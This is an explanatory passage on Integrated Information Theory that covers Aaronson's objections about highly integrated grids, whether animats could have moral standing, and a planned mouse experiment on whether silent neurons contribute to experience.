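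Tononi and Aaronson disagree about whether common sense can count as evidence. Tononi points out that people once found it obvious that the Sun goes round the Earth. Aaronson replies that a definition has to fit the clear cases before we can trust it on unclear ones. If a new thermometer shows that boiling water is colder than ice, the thermometer is wrong. He thinks that, for consciousness, agreement with common sense is "basically the only test available to us".

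Adam McKenty, a reader of Aaronson's blog, gave a good answer to the thermometer example. We can feel heat in many objects, but each of us knows consciousness directly in only one case, our own. Someone who had only ever felt heat in an electric kettle might think that a frying pan couldn't be hot because it has no plug. Our intuitions about grids could be wrong for the same reason. However, this shows only that the intuition is unreliable, and gives no reason to think that the grid is conscious.

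Aaronson's strongest point is about consistency. Tononi counts the cerebellum's apparently low integration as a success for IIT, because removing the cerebellum hardly affects a person's consciousness. But the cerebellum might have a separate consciousness that it can't report. Aaronson asks why, if we can dismiss that possibility as implausible, we can't also dismiss the idea that the grid is conscious.

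IIT's supporters have a partial answer. The theory predicts where the border of a person's main complex lies, and people's reports are evidence about which parts of the brain contribute to the experiences they report. These reports can support IIT's prediction that the cerebellum lies outside that border, even if no one knows whether the cerebellum has experiences of its own. But this support doesn't extend to IIT's claims about systems that can't report anything, such as grids and animats.

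Barrett and colleagues offer a different defence. They think the objection confuses high Φ with a lot of consciousness, and that one should also consider how much an experience changes over time and how complex it is. An inactive grid stays inactive, so its experience never changes. According to IIT, the grid would experience only empty space, without even a sense of time. They conclude that it would have only a minimal kind of consciousness despite its high Φ, which they admit is still counterintuitive.

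This defence makes the conclusion less alarming, but only if the grid is inactive. Aaronson's systems can take each output as their next input, so their states keep changing. The defence also revises IIT as its founders present it. Barrett and colleagues say that an unchanging grid would have one experience when someone assembled it and none after that, whereas Tononi and Boly say that an experience exists as a structure here and now and is not a process. The 2023 version of IIT also explicitly treats Φ as the quantity of consciousness.

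Evolved block-catchers have such low Φ that they hardly raise this problem. PQRS has a far higher Φ under IIT 4.0, but nobody can say whether that is high without a value for a human brain to compare it with.

### Feeling, interests and moral standing

Nothing good or bad happens to an animat when it succeeds or fails, even though one that steers away from large blocks can look as if it wants to avoid them. In the 2014 block-catching study, the program used fitness only to choose which genomes to copy, and the animat got no signal during its life about whether a trial went well. If the researchers swapped the labels "catch" and "avoid", the best Task 4 animat would make exactly the same movements, but its score would fall from 125 out of 128 to 3.

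Like animats, animals don't experience their evolutionary fitness, but many animals have states such as pain and hunger that register how well they are doing. A philosopher could still say that an animat has interests because evolution gave it a function. On that view, plants would have interests too, and an animat would have them whether or not it felt anything.

A positive Φ doesn't establish feeling in this sense, even if IIT is right. Tononi and Boly say that an experience need not contain pain, emotion or a sense of self. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to see how IIT could capture the capacity for suffering at all. To conclude from an animat's Φ that it has moral standing, someone would need at least three further premises:

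1. IIT is right about what consciousness is.
2. The physical system has a positive Φ, and not just the model of it.
3. Either the system's experience feels good or bad to it, or any experience at all is enough for moral standing.

For a simulated animat, the first premise rules out the second, because according to IIT the computer running the simulation doesn't have the animat's causal structure. An animat built from separate physical units might satisfy the second premise, but the third would still need an argument.

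Under IIT, the weaker option in the third premise, that any experience is enough for moral standing, would give moral standing to almost everything. According to Barrett and colleagues, the theory implies that all matter belongs to some conscious system at every moment, though most of these systems are tiny and have almost no content. They suggest calling these simplest cases "proto-consciousness", which might ease worries about granting rights too widely but doesn't settle which experiences matter morally.

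An animat's zero Φ is also a reason to deny it moral standing only if IIT is right and only conscious beings can have moral standing.

### A prediction about silent neurons

Small networks are more useful for deriving predictions that researchers can test elsewhere. One surprising prediction comes from IIT's claim that silent neurons can contribute to an experience.

In the two-unit copying loop, if A and B are both off, they stay off, and Φ is 1 under IIT 3.0. Now suppose someone damages B so that it can never turn on. Both units are still off at every step, so a recording of their activity looks the same as before, but Φ is zero because A can no longer affect B. Under IIT, a unit that happens to be off therefore differs from one that can't turn on, while under a theory that ties experience to activity alone, the damage makes no difference.

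To turn this into an experiment, researchers need to know which experience should change. For this, IIT's supporters use another small model, a grid of units that each connect to their neighbours. Barrett and colleagues explain that an unbroken patch of the grid contributes to the cause-effect structure as a whole because dividing it would cut a connection, whereas two separate patches don't contribute jointly because they have no connection to cut. The unbroken patches overlap as the regions we can pick out in our visual field do, so IIT's supporters propose that grid-like parts of the visual cortex account for the experience of space. If so, disabling some of the neurons in such a grid should change how space looks, even if those neurons were already silent.

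Researchers are preparing to test this in mice as part of INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration in which supporters of rival theories design the tests together. The project compares IIT with two theories based on predictive processing, the idea that the brain constructs perception by predicting its sensory input. On these two theories, experience depends on the activity of neurons. The protocol in *Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics* (Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues, 2025) uses light to control selected neurons in the visual cortex. The researchers plan to inactivate neurons that are already almost silent and see whether this changes the animals' perception of where things are. IIT predicts a change, and the other two theories predict none.

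Bartlett (2022), in *Does integrated information theory make testable predictions*, questions whether anyone can test such a prediction. The copying loop illustrates the difficulty. A motor that copies A stays off whether B is intact or damaged, so the animat's behaviour reveals nothing about the change in Φ. Similarly, a neuron that sends no signals has no immediate effect on a mouse's behaviour. If disabling the neuron changes that behaviour, a critic can say that it wasn't completely silent, or that it would have fired when the mouse made its choice. If behaviour stays the same, a supporter of IIT can say that the experience changed but the mouse had no way to show it. Agreeing on the predictions in advance makes the supporter's reply harder to use. The critic's objection is partly technical, because researchers can record from other neurons to check whether their activity changed.

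Researchers also have to infer what a mouse sees from its behavior. People can describe what they see, but this way of controlling neurons isn't practical in healthy volunteers. Albantakis points to a related prediction, testable in people, that changing the connections within the main complex should change experience even if activity stays the same.

In 2025, Albantakis described the silent-neuron prediction as still under evaluation. The INTREPID team published its protocol in February 2025 and appears to have published no results from the experiment by October 2026.
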